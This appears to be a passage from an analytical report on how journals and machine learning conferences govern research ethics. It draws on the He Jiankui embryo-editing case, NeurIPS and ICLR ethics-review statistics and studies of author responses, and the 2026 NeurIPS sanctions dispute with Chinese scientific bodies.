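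Confidential reporting might work earlier than a refusal to publish. Ferrell compiled a list of about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what He Jiankui was doing before it became public. Some had known since before the first pregnancy. Quake told another expert about the pregnancy in April 2018, and the expert replied that he had assumed somebody had already done it. Any of these people could have alerted the authorities months before an editor received a manuscript. The WHO committee recommended a mechanism for reporting such concerns. It also admitted, as Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) noted, that publicising research would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists.

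### Whether embryo-editing companies need journals

Demand for He's skills continued after the scandal. In *Fertility Clinics Sought Advice from Scientist Who CRISPRed Babies*, Hou described emails in which a clinic in Dubai and others asked He for help with editing embryos, although he had no published paper and scientists around the world had condemned him.

He left prison in 2022, opened a laboratory in Beijing and said he would develop gene therapies for rare diseases. In 2023 he posted a proposal on Twitter for editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease, this time without starting a pregnancy. Social media let him announce research plans without going through an editor.

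Private companies have since entered the field. In October 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company, also planned to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Neither had announced a pregnancy, and both said they would start with laboratory research.

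Such companies could raise money from investors and eventually sell a service to parents without publishing a paper. Their main obstacle is the law. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from allowing the creation of genetically modified children, so a company would have to persuade Congress to lift the ban or work abroad. Fertility medicine has a precedent for working abroad. John Zhang used DNA from a third person to help a couple have a child in 2016, and did the procedure in Mexico because US rules did not allow it.

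Journals may still have some influence while the technique remains illegal in most places. A company that wants to change the law needs to convince legislators and doctors that the technique is safe, and peer-reviewed papers would help. It also needs to recruit scientists, who may want to publish and keep their reputations. Journals would lose some of this influence once a country licensed the technique, because the company could then submit its data to the regulator and advertise to parents directly. A company willing to operate where no regulator asks for data would need journals even less.

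## What ethics review at machine learning conferences has found and changed

Machine learning conferences cannot give every paper the scrutiny that *JAMA* reportedly gave He Jiankui's manuscript. A large conference can receive more than 10,000 papers at once, and each usually gets only a few reviewers, who may know little about research ethics. Since 2020, NeurIPS has therefore asked a second group of reviewers to look at papers that raise ethical concerns, and its organisers have published figures on the results. Another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), makes public even the papers it rejects, so outsiders can see what the authors did next.

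### From the author's checklist to the chairs' decision

Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, authors first fill in a checklist of 16 questions about their own paper, answering yes, no or not applicable with a sentence or two of justification. One question is whether the research conforms in every respect with the conference's Code of Ethics, and others cover harm to society and safeguards for risky models or data. NeurIPS (2026) says in its paper template that it will reject any submission without a checklist, but that answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

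Peer reviewers then fill in a form, where they either tick a box for minor or no ethical concerns or raise an ethics flag, which refers the paper to specialists. To raise a flag, they choose from eight kinds of major concern, ranging from improper research on human subjects to environmental impact. If a violation is obvious, as with a paper on making autonomous weapons deadlier, the reviewer should skip the specialists and tell the area chair, who manages the paper's review.

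Ethics reviewers are volunteers and take up to five papers each. In 2026 the conference gave them two weeks in July, and about three more weeks for late requests. They comment on a paper's risks and suggest remedies, such as restricting access to a data set. The authors can reply, and the other reviewers and the area chair consider the comments when they deliberate.

The most serious cases go to the program chairs, who run the conference's review process. They can reject a paper, and in 2021 they also accepted some on condition that the authors made specific changes. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to investigate a paper even after publication, revoke its published status and inform the authors' institutions.

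Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS have no authority to reject papers. The conference's call for ethics reviewers describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process" for acceptance or rejection (NeurIPS, 2026). The program chairs may reject a paper in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality, but when this happened in the past, the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

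Ethics can still affect the decision through the ordinary reviewers' scores. Under the scoring guide, a paper with unaddressed ethical problems should not get either of the two highest scores and may get the lowest. Under the handbook, a reviewer who asks for an ethics review is also signaling that the paper has concerns that would justify rejection if confirmed. Judging by its record, the conference appears to apply a much less strict standard.

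### From impact statements to a code of ethics

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed using peer review to make computer scientists confront the possible harms of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS piloted ethics review and required authors to write statements about the broader impact of their research. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) notes that the conference later changed the statement requirement. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2021 was the first year in which every flagged paper received an ethics review, regardless of how likely it was to be accepted on technical grounds.

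Authors can meet a requirement for an impact statement by adding a paragraph to a finished paper, without asking anyone to approve the experiment. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021. Dozens of researchers contributed to it, and it borrowed from an existing reproducibility checklist and other conferences' ethics questions (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors must still consider possible harms, but the current rules let them discuss these anywhere in the paper.

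The organisers released a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and, according to NeurIPS, adopted the full Code in April 2023. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) allowed area chairs to reject papers for gross violations. The 2026 handbook gives that power to the program chairs. Both documents treat such rejections as rare.

None of these rules requires anyone to examine a project before it starts. The closest thing is advice in the NeurIPS (2021) checklist guidelines, which encouraged authors to read the questions early because doing so would probably improve how they did their research. Some researchers may have gone to an ethics committee before starting because they knew the question was coming, but counting flags would not detect that effect.

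### What authors must report about ethics approval

Authors give a single answer to Question 15 of the checklist, which covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether participants were told about them, and whether an IRB or equivalent body approved the study. Authors who obtained approval should say so clearly in the paper.

This is a weak attestation because NeurIPS keeps authors anonymous during review. The initial submission must leave out anything that would identify them, such as the name of the institution that reviewed the study, so reviewers cannot contact the committee or judge its independence. Authors can add the name to the final version, after the conference has accepted the paper. Under Cambridge University Press's guidelines, by contrast, a journal editor has the committee's name and an approval number from the start.

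*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes the organisers' 2024 test of a tool that used a language model to check authors' checklist answers. Only the authors saw the results, so the tool could help an honest author notice a missing statement but gave reviewers no evidence that a statement was true.

NeurIPS also does not require approval from a formal committee (IRB), although questions about IRBs came up several times in 2022. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) explain that the organisers decided against requiring it because access to IRBs varies so much between countries. The informal alternative allowed in the NeurIPS Code is fair to researchers whose universities have no committee, but it rules out the requirement one journal adopted after its COPE case, that every author supply an approval or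 a letter of exemption.

Reviewers' flags give some idea of how often approval is missing or doubtful. In 2021 they flagged 30 main-track papers for "responsible research practice", a category that includes IRB review and documentation. According to Bengio and colleagues, one common problem was that projects clearly involving human subjects had not gone through an IRB. In 2023 reviewers flagged 61 papers in the same category.

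These figures cannot show what share of AI papers with human participants report ethics approval, because the category also covers other problems and reviewers flag only what they notice. To measure that share, an auditor would have to check every paper with human participants for a statement of approval, as Rogers and colleagues did for transplant research.

Even authors who study peer review report approval differently. The 2021 program chairs ran an experiment on their own reviewers and stated that an IRB had approved it and judged the risks no greater than those of ordinary review. A team from MIT and Harvard that interviewed authors about ethics flags in 2026 wrote only that the interviews took place "after internal review", so a reader cannot tell whether a university committee or the researchers' own colleagues did the review.

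### One rejection from 265 flagged papers

NeurIPS first ran ethics review at full scale in 2021, with 105 ethics reviewers. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 main-track submissions, or 2.9%. Bengio and colleagues report that the most common reasons were inappropriate applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47), though reviewers could give more than one. Many of the integrity flags were probably misplaced, because the form wrongly listed plagiarism as an ethics issue when reviewers should have reported it directly to the program chairs.

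Most of the concerns were not serious enough to prevent publication. Ethics reviewers often asked only that the paper discuss the problem. Sometimes they wanted more, such as extra experiments, a different data set or limits on who could obtain the code. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made the recommended changes, and all eight eventually appeared at the conference.

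The chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. They concluded that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. With more time, this paper might also have been accepted conditionally. A separate track for data sets and benchmarks joined the process late. Its reviewers flagged ten papers, and the conference rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons.

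Ethics review formally changed the outcome for nine of the 265 flagged main-track papers, or about 3%. It may have had a wider informal effect, since the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, it would have accepted about 68 of the flagged papers instead of about 42.

However, ethics may not explain that difference, because the flagged papers may have been weaker to begin with. Some reviewers flagged papers they just disliked, for example because the results were badly presented. Authors also withdrew 29% of the flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. Some may have withdrawn because of the flag and others because of poor technical reviews.

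The ethics reviewers often disagreed with the reviewers who had flagged the papers, and with each other. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both ethics reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% of the papers that had two ethics reviews, both saw one in about 39%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%.

Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that used data sets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They also found unflagged work on surveillance and on generating faces and voices. The chairs searched only for problems they already knew about, so they probably missed others.

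### Two committees reading the same papers

An experiment that year measured how much a flag depended on who reviewed the paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how the program chairs picked 10% of submissions at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and randomly split the reviewers into two committees without telling them about the experiment. When the first reviews went to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration.

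One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22. They agreed on only three, or 7% of the 42 papers flagged in total.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been:

882 × (23/882) × (22/882) ≈ 0.6 papers

The actual overlap was about five times as large, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But flags would still be an unreliable way for a conference to catch unethical work. When one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 32%. Even at the top of that range, the second committee would miss about two thirds of the papers the first had flagged.

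Acceptance decisions were also inconsistent, though less so. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it about half the time. Flags may be less consistent because it takes only one person to raise a flag. Across the whole conference, only eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer.

The academic in the earlier model starts to skip ethics review if the chance of refusal falls below about 34%. The NeurIPS figures suggest that this chance is low, although they do not measure it directly because most flags had nothing to do with missing approval. A paper that skipped ethics review would be refused only if a reviewer noticed and the chairs then rejected it, which they did with very few flagged papers.

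### The counts for 2022 and 2023

NeurIPS has published two different counts of flagged papers for 2022. Luccioni and colleagues reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, a total of 500. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 for the same conference, a total of 474. In the later post, NeurIPS called its statistics preliminary and did not explain the difference.

| Year and track | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share flagged |
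|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022, main | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | 4.0% or 3.5% |
| 2022, datasets | 447 | 81 or 112 | 18% or 25% |
| 2023, main | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |
| 2023, datasets | 976 | 107 | 11% |

The discrepancy affects a conclusion the organisers drew in 2023. They were pleased that reviewers had flagged fewer datasets papers even though submissions had more than doubled, and they saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The number fell from 112 to 107 by their own count, but rose from 81 to 107 by the 2022 count. The share of papers flagged fell on either count, but better instructions to reviewers could also have reduced it by preventing false alarms.

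False alarms were common in 2022. In the main track, reviewers flagged 115 papers without choosing a specific issue, and the organisers checked these by hand and found no apparent problem in 103. In the datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent problem. Of the other 31, Luccioni and colleagues classed two as having minor problems and 25 as having serious ones. The problems in the remaining four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track chairs made the final decisions on those four, but Luccioni and colleagues do not report them.

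The reasons for flagging main-track papers also seemed to change sharply. Flags for discrimination, bias and fairness rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023, and their share of the total rose from 13% to 31%. NeurIPS reported that the rate had nearly tripled, but it had divided the 2023 figure by the 2022 total. Part of the rise in share may be due to a change in the form. Reviewers had to name an area in 2023, whereas in 2022 they could flag a paper without naming one or answer "I don't know", and many did.

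Other conferences have had similar trouble with careless flags. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for reviewers in computational linguistics, report that a substantial number of papers are flagged only because a section is missing or the authors filled in a checklist incorrectly. The schedule is also tight. The ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* for 2025 allowed at least 48 hours between the ethics reviewers' recommendations and the announcement of decisions.

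Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, counted 107 ICLR submissions flagged for ethics concerns in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The conference also grew during those years, and reviewers may have become more willing to flag submissions, so the increase does not show that research became less ethical.

### What authors did after ICLR turned them down

Nishi and colleagues studied whether authors changed their research once the reviewers who had flagged it could no longer influence the outcome. They used ICLR because NeurIPS and a third major conference, ICML, publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with their 185,194 reviews, and found that 2,498 submissions had an ethics flag.

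Of these papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. Nishi and colleagues searched a public index of research papers for later versions, which was difficult because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors. The search produced 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to 601 likely matches. They read each pair and kept 446 as resubmissions.

They then compared the parts of each paper that the flag concerned. Changes to consent, oversight or access to data counted as changes in procedure, and changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design counted as changes in method. Changes that only reworded claims or added a discussion of harms counted as mainly rhetorical.

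| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedure and method | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedure | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly method | 5 | 1% |

Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changed in procedure or method. In the more substantial changes, authors removed information that identified people, restricted access to data, added safety tests, or introduced consent or IRB review. But IRB review added between submissions does not protect people who have already taken part, unless the researchers repeat the study or the committee orders a remedy.

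Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to find out why authors acted as they did. They chose a mix of 11 papers where the research appeared to have changed, eight where it did not, and six whose authors had already been following the relevant practice. Authors often replied at length while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some made partial concessions that were missing from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could reasonably expect a new set of reviewers not to mention it.

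The team also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. The first described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers" and had mainly added tables and metrics. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged. This author compared review to a coin flip, which is only a mild exaggeration because two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same paper.

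The second author's case fits the argument less well. This author called peer review an editorial process and had cut the part that reviewers criticised, but the team had also done a large amount of new research, recruiting 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling. It is unclear whether the ethics flag contributed to this, and three volunteers cannot show what most authors think.

### How far the ICLR findings can be trusted

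The study's most important limitation, which Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it leaves out any projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, since there was no later paper to find. Those would be the strongest cases of a flag changing research.

Authors may have abandoned many projects because of the flag, since the team traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers and the fate of the other 1,411 is unknown. If, for illustration, a tenth of the untraced papers were abandoned for this reason, adding these 141 projects to the traced papers would raise the share that changed from 17% to 37%. Most of the untraced papers probably disappeared for other reasons, such as weak results or a student leaving, or reappeared in a form the search missed. But the number abandoned over ethics cannot be estimated from the study.

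The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers had the most influence over these papers' authors, who may have fixed the problem to secure acceptance. All eight papers that the NeurIPS 2021 chairs accepted conditionally would have been in this group.

False alarms make the results look worse than they are. If ICLR's reviewers raised false alarms as often as NeurIPS's did in 2021, about a third of the flagged papers had no real ethical issue and needed no changes. If none of the 76 changed papers was among them, about 26% of the genuine problems led to a change in the research.

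Other weaknesses could bias the figure in the opposite direction. Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway. Four researchers classified the papers and met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

The study is still good evidence that authors who continued a flagged project after ICLR rejected it usually left the methods and procedures in question unchanged. It is weaker evidence that ethics review has little effect overall, and it cannot measure deterrence, because researchers who sought approval before their first submission gave reviewers nothing to flag.

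### The organisers' defence

NeurIPS organisers have consistently said that ethics review is meant to prompt reflection, not to police submissions. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" at that early stage. A year later, Luccioni and colleagues argued that the conference should establish norms and teach authors about possible harms instead of penalising them, partly because laws and ethical standards differ between countries. In 2026 NeurIPS still described ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

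On this view, the 153 ICLR papers that changed mainly in wording were partial successes, since their authors had at least thought about the problem and told readers about it. Education might also influence an author's next project more than the current one, which comparing two versions of the same paper would miss. The 217 papers with no visible change are harder to explain, although some of them must have been flagged by mistake.

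Modest evidence suggests that authors engage with ethics reviews. In 2021 they replied to 140 of 452 reviews (31%). Some told the organisers that the comments had helped them improve their papers, but authors who want a paper accepted have an obvious reason to thank its reviewers.

NeurIPS may have changed more research by prompting institutions to set up their own ethics reviews than by flagging papers. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up such reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Unlike a conference, an institution can stop a project before it begins. However, this account comes from the conference's own ethics chairs, who do not say how many projects these institutions stopped or altered. A company that reviews its own work can also relax its standards when they become expensive.

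Reviewing every flagged paper, as NeurIPS began to do in 2021, educates the most authors. Concentrating on papers that are otherwise good enough to accept would deter misconduct better, because only their authors can lose a publication over ethics. Publicity would also help deter others, but NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it publishes an ethics review only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to release the review.

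Cranor and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that conferences publish the number of ethics reviews and their broad outcomes but keep the details confidential. NeurIPS did roughly this for 2021. Its post about 2023 gives the number of flags but not how many papers the chairs rejected or accepted on conditions, so readers cannot tell whether a penalty had become more or less likely.

### Proposals for earlier review and lasting flags

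Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit a paper to a new conference. Authors would state in confidence the kind of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the concern. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, so it could not prejudice them against the paper.

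This would make it harder for authors to escape a flag by submitting the same paper elsewhere, which would usually work if a second committee repeats a flag only about 13% of the time. Using a separate ethics reviewer would also avoid a conflict with existing rules, since NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews in case they reveal who wrote it.

The scheme depends on accurate answers from authors, and most of the late registrants who responded to *The BMJ*'s question about trial registration answered incorrectly. A conference could check ICLR's public records, but it would need the organisers' help to check papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML. The conferences could share a confidential list of flagged papers. NeurIPS already allows itself to tell "sister conferences" who has broken its rules, so this would not be a big change, although most flagged authors have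 broken no rule.

Mistaken flags would cause more harm if they followed a paper from one conference to the next. A carelessly ticked box now wastes some of the authors' time, but under the proposal they might have to explain it at every conference they tried. A fair version would let ethics reviewers cancel flags they found baseless, so that only confirmed concerns carried over. Authors could still avoid the system by posting a preprint or choosing a journal that does not ask about earlier flags.

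The other main proposal is to review projects earlier. Conferences could require authors to submit a short ethics plan before the full paper, while they can still change how they collect data or design an experiment. Like trial registration, this would require researchers to submit a plan before they knew their results. It is also the only proposal that could protect the participants in the study under review.

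Requiring a plan for every project would take a very large number of reviewers. NeurIPS received 13,321 submissions in 2023. Assigning two ethics reviewers to each, with five papers per reviewer, would have required more than 5,300 people, but 396 volunteered. Many projects also never become papers. Authors often do not know at the start which conference they will submit to, so several conferences would have to accept the same plan.

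Conferences could more realistically require early review only for studies that involve human participants or sensitive personal data, and accept an ethics committee's dated approval in place of a plan. Researchers at universities with a committee would have little extra to do. Researchers without access to one could use a shared panel of volunteers, similar to the pool of expert advisers that Cranor and colleagues suggest. This rule would still miss most concerns about how people might misuse a model, because the studies that raise them often have no participants.

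Nishi and colleagues also recommend matching ethics reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, since authors dismiss criticism they think rests on a misunderstanding. In 2021, NeurIPS had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in discrimination and bias for 34 flagged papers, but only 13 with legal expertise for 28.

After their keyword search in 2021, the organisers, Bengio and colleagues, recommended that future chairs search every submission for common problems early in the process. This reform would take the least work, and because a search treats all papers alike, it would reduce the role of luck in which ones get flagged. It works well for withdrawn data sets, which can be searched for by name, but would work less well for missing ethics approval, because authors can pass the search by writing that they had it.

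## The 2026 NeurIPS sanctions rule and who holds power over whom

In March 2026 NeurIPS published a rule that seemed to bar researchers at Huawei and many other Chinese organisations from submitting papers, then narrowed it four days later amid a boycott. The rule was about US sanctions, not research ethics, but the dispute is still a useful test of whether a conference can exclude authors in other countries, because an ethics rule with real penalties would need the same power.

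### What the handbook said

NeurIPS announced the rule in its handbook for authors and reviewers on Monday 23 March. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* and The Wire China all give that date. Reuters' first report, carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, said only that the change had come earlier that week.

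The NeurIPS Foundation, the Californian non-profit that runs the conference, said US law barred it from providing services to people representing sanctioned institutions. It counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, and concluded that it could not accept these institutions' papers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis that quotes the clause, traces much of the trouble to a handbook link to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The tool covers several lists with different legal effects.

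The strictest US sanctions list names Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). The US government freezes their assets and forbids Americans to do business with them. A separate list covers companies that the government links to China's military industry, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. That list only bars Americans from trading the companies' securities, which does not affect academic papers, but the handbook did not distinguish between the two lists.

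Some press accounts added to the confusion. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page describes Huawei and SMIC as being on the SDN list, and Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes the corrected clause as if it were the original. It is also unclear how many institutions the link appeared to bar. The Wire China refers to dozens of Chinese entities in the database, while Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, gives about 873 on the SDN list alone. If Tang is right, all 873 remained barred after the correction, though many presumably do no AI research.

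### The boycott and the apology

On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society for computer scientists, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless NeurIPS restored every institution's right to submit. Global Times reported that the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott the next day and announced plans to take NeurIPS off its own list.

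Some researchers outside China refused to help too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers for the conference that year. The Transmitter reported that she had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country but thought the policy absurd and unfair. Some Chinese scientists also turned down invitations to help oversee peer review, according to The Wire China.

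NeurIPS posted a vague first reply on X on 26 March. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, announced that it would stop funding travel to the conference and would not count its 2026 papers as achievements. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* dates these measures a day earlier, but CAST's statement is dated 27 March, and Yicai Global (2026) reported it at 11:06 that day. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards.

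NeurIPS (2026) kept its apology on its home page. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team, and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required. Under the corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses submissions from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It will consider authors the government has classed as "Non-SDN". The corrected text still places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, a small sign of how unfamiliar conference organisers are with sanctions law.

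The timing suggests that the boycott made NeurIPS act sooner. It is less clear that it forced the conference to give up anything it wanted, since NeurIPS says it was correcting an error, and critics outside China were also pressing it. NeurIPS kept its ban on SDNs, which it says the law requires, and the Chinese societies regained only the access that NeurIPS had already been free to grant.

### What NeurIPS would lose without Chinese researchers

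The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Estimates of China's share vary widely. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps the industry, in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes only 12% to 15% of accepted papers to mainland institutions, which would be roughly 630 to 790 papers. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless they are based on different ways of counting papers. On either estimate, NeurIPS would have lost hundreds of papers if every Chinese institution had stayed away.

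The conference also depends on volunteers, with more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs in 2025. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that losing reviewers would do more damage than losing authors, because a conference can make up for fewer submissions by accepting a larger share of them. But if the same people stop submitting and reviewing, the workload falls along with the number of reviewers. NeurIPS would have been worst off if Chinese authors had kept submitting but refused to review, or if many more reviewers abroad had done what Tan did.

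Chinese companies contribute money as well. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor in 2025 and had a recruiting booth at the conference. Huawei had sponsored it in earlier years. But the foundation's public list of board members for 2025 included nobody from a mainland Chinese institution. Without a seat on the board, Chinese researchers could influence the rule mainly by withholding their papers and labour.

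### How a funder can lower the value of a paper

A conference can punish authors only by withholding something they want. Much of what they want comes from other people, such as the employer who promotes them for a NeurIPS paper or the funder who counts it in a grant application. If those people stop giving credit for the paper, being refused by the conference matters less to the author, however strict its reviewers are.

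The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would redirect the travel money to domestic conferences, or to international ones that respected the rights of Chinese scholars. Researchers applying for CAST-funded projects could no longer list a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their "representative achievements", the works applicants submit as evidence of their ability. NeurIPS could not overrule either measure.

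In the earlier model, the academic values publication at 100 and seeks ethics review only while that value, *V*, stays above 35. If a funder cut the paper's value to the academic by two thirds, *V* would fall to about 33 and the academic would skip ethics review, even though the conference was enforcing its rule exactly as before and the funder had never mentioned ethics.

Funders could also use the same power to strengthen an ethics rule. If a national funder refused to count any paper without ethics approval, authors could not avoid the penalty by publishing in a journal with weaker ethics requirements.

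CAST's actual measure was much milder than the cut in the example. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a second statement that CAST issued after the apology. CAST kept the measure but said it would not interfere with researchers' decisions to submit, and that those who paid their own way or had other funding could still attend. It would continue to recognise NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier. Researchers with 2026 papers could ask the relevant national society to assess them, and CAST would give credit based on the society's conclusion. Universities and other employers could still set their own policies.

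On paper, a Chinese researcher would lose some travel money and automatic credit in one organisation's projects. Informal pressure may have mattered more. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST had not forbidden them to submit, but they could not be sure that a future employer would not hold it against them.

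### Whether the measure lasted

CAST does not appear to have lifted the measure. It was still in force in April, when The Wire China reported on the aftermath, and no later change seems to have been announced. The measure applied to only one year's conference, so CAST may never need to withdraw it formally. In its second statement, CAST said the treatment of papers from 2027 onwards would depend on circumstances.

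There is no sign that the CCF carried out its threat. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议*, a web page of CCF-recommended conferences, lists NeurIPS at the top rank, A, next to its May 2026 deadlines. This is weak evidence, because the page is undated and university staff may not have updated the ranking after the dispute.

There is no good evidence on whether Chinese submissions fell, and NeurIPS has not published a breakdown of its 2026 submissions by country. Authors had to decide by early May, and one researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit, partly because his collaborators worked in different regions and for different employers. In August, NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, a significant increase on the previous year, but did not say where they came from. Its organising committee still included researchers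 from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, so Chinese participation had not collapsed, although the number of papers could still have fallen considerably.

Even a comparison by country would be hard to interpret, because submissions to NeurIPS have been rising quickly, from just under 9,500 in 2020. The number from China could grow in 2026 and still be smaller than it would have been without the dispute. Attendance would be even harder to interpret, because visas and travel costs also affect who comes.

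In the longer term, Chinese venues may compete more strongly with NeurIPS. According to a scientist involved in one Chinese AI conference, national scientific bodies approached organisers in the weeks after the dispute to discuss how to make their events more competitive. If Chinese employers came to value those conferences as highly as NeurIPS, an author refused by NeurIPS could get most of the same credit by publishing at one of them. In the model, the academic would then skip ethics review. Chinese conferences could prevent this by adopting the same ethics requirements, but they are not obliged to.

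### The law that binds a conference

Critics suggested moving the foundation or the conference out of the United States. Moving only the conference would not have helped, since NeurIPS had already chosen Sydney as its main site for 2026 and the foundation was still subject to US law. Moving the foundation might free it from some US rules but would subject it to the laws of another country, which could also impose sanctions.

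*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that no court has directly ruled on whether peer review is a prohibited service under US law when the author is an SDN. The law exempts information and informational materials, but the exemption may protect only finished work, not the editing that produces it. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could have said whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions.

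In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. This allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many computing journals, to continue reviewing and editing work from Iran, Cuba and three other countries. In 2019 the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the CCF protested much as it did in 2026. That dispute ended when the US Commerce Department clarified that its export controls did not cover peer review. NeurIPS's correction is less secure than either of those decisions, because it depends on the foundation's own reading of the law, which OFAC has not endorsed.

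Where the law clearly applies, support from peer reviewers does not help. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* reports that ICLR accepted a paper for an oral presentation, one of the conference's most prominent slots, then rejected it after the chairs noticed that the authors had done the work at a sanctioned Russian institute. The account relies on a social-media post, so it needs confirmation.

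### Would an ethics rule meet the same resistance?

NeurIPS could tell its critics that US law left it no choice about Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), but it chooses its own ethics requirements. Organised authors might therefore find a stricter ethics rule easier to overturn than a sanctions rule.

They would also have less reason to try. The CCF demanded equal treatment for all institutions, and requiring every author to obtain ethics approval treats them equally. The Chinese societies directed their protests at the sanctions clause, although the same handbook contains the conference's Code of Ethics, which applies to authors everywhere. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because conference ethics review has led to so few rejections that authors have had little to resist.

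A neutrally worded rule could still cause a dispute. The sanctions clause named no country, whereas the transplant society's 2022 policy openly refused data from Chinese donors, but Chinese researchers still saw the clause as an attack on China because of who was on the lists. Strictly requiring approval by a formal committee could cause similar resentment in countries where few researchers have access to one, unless NeurIPS first offered them a shared review panel.

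The organisers would also benefit from consulting national societies such as the CCF before announcing a stricter rule. A society that was not consulted could tell its members to publish elsewhere, but if it had helped write the rule, it might count refused papers against their authors.

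## What frontier AI labs lose if they are refused publication

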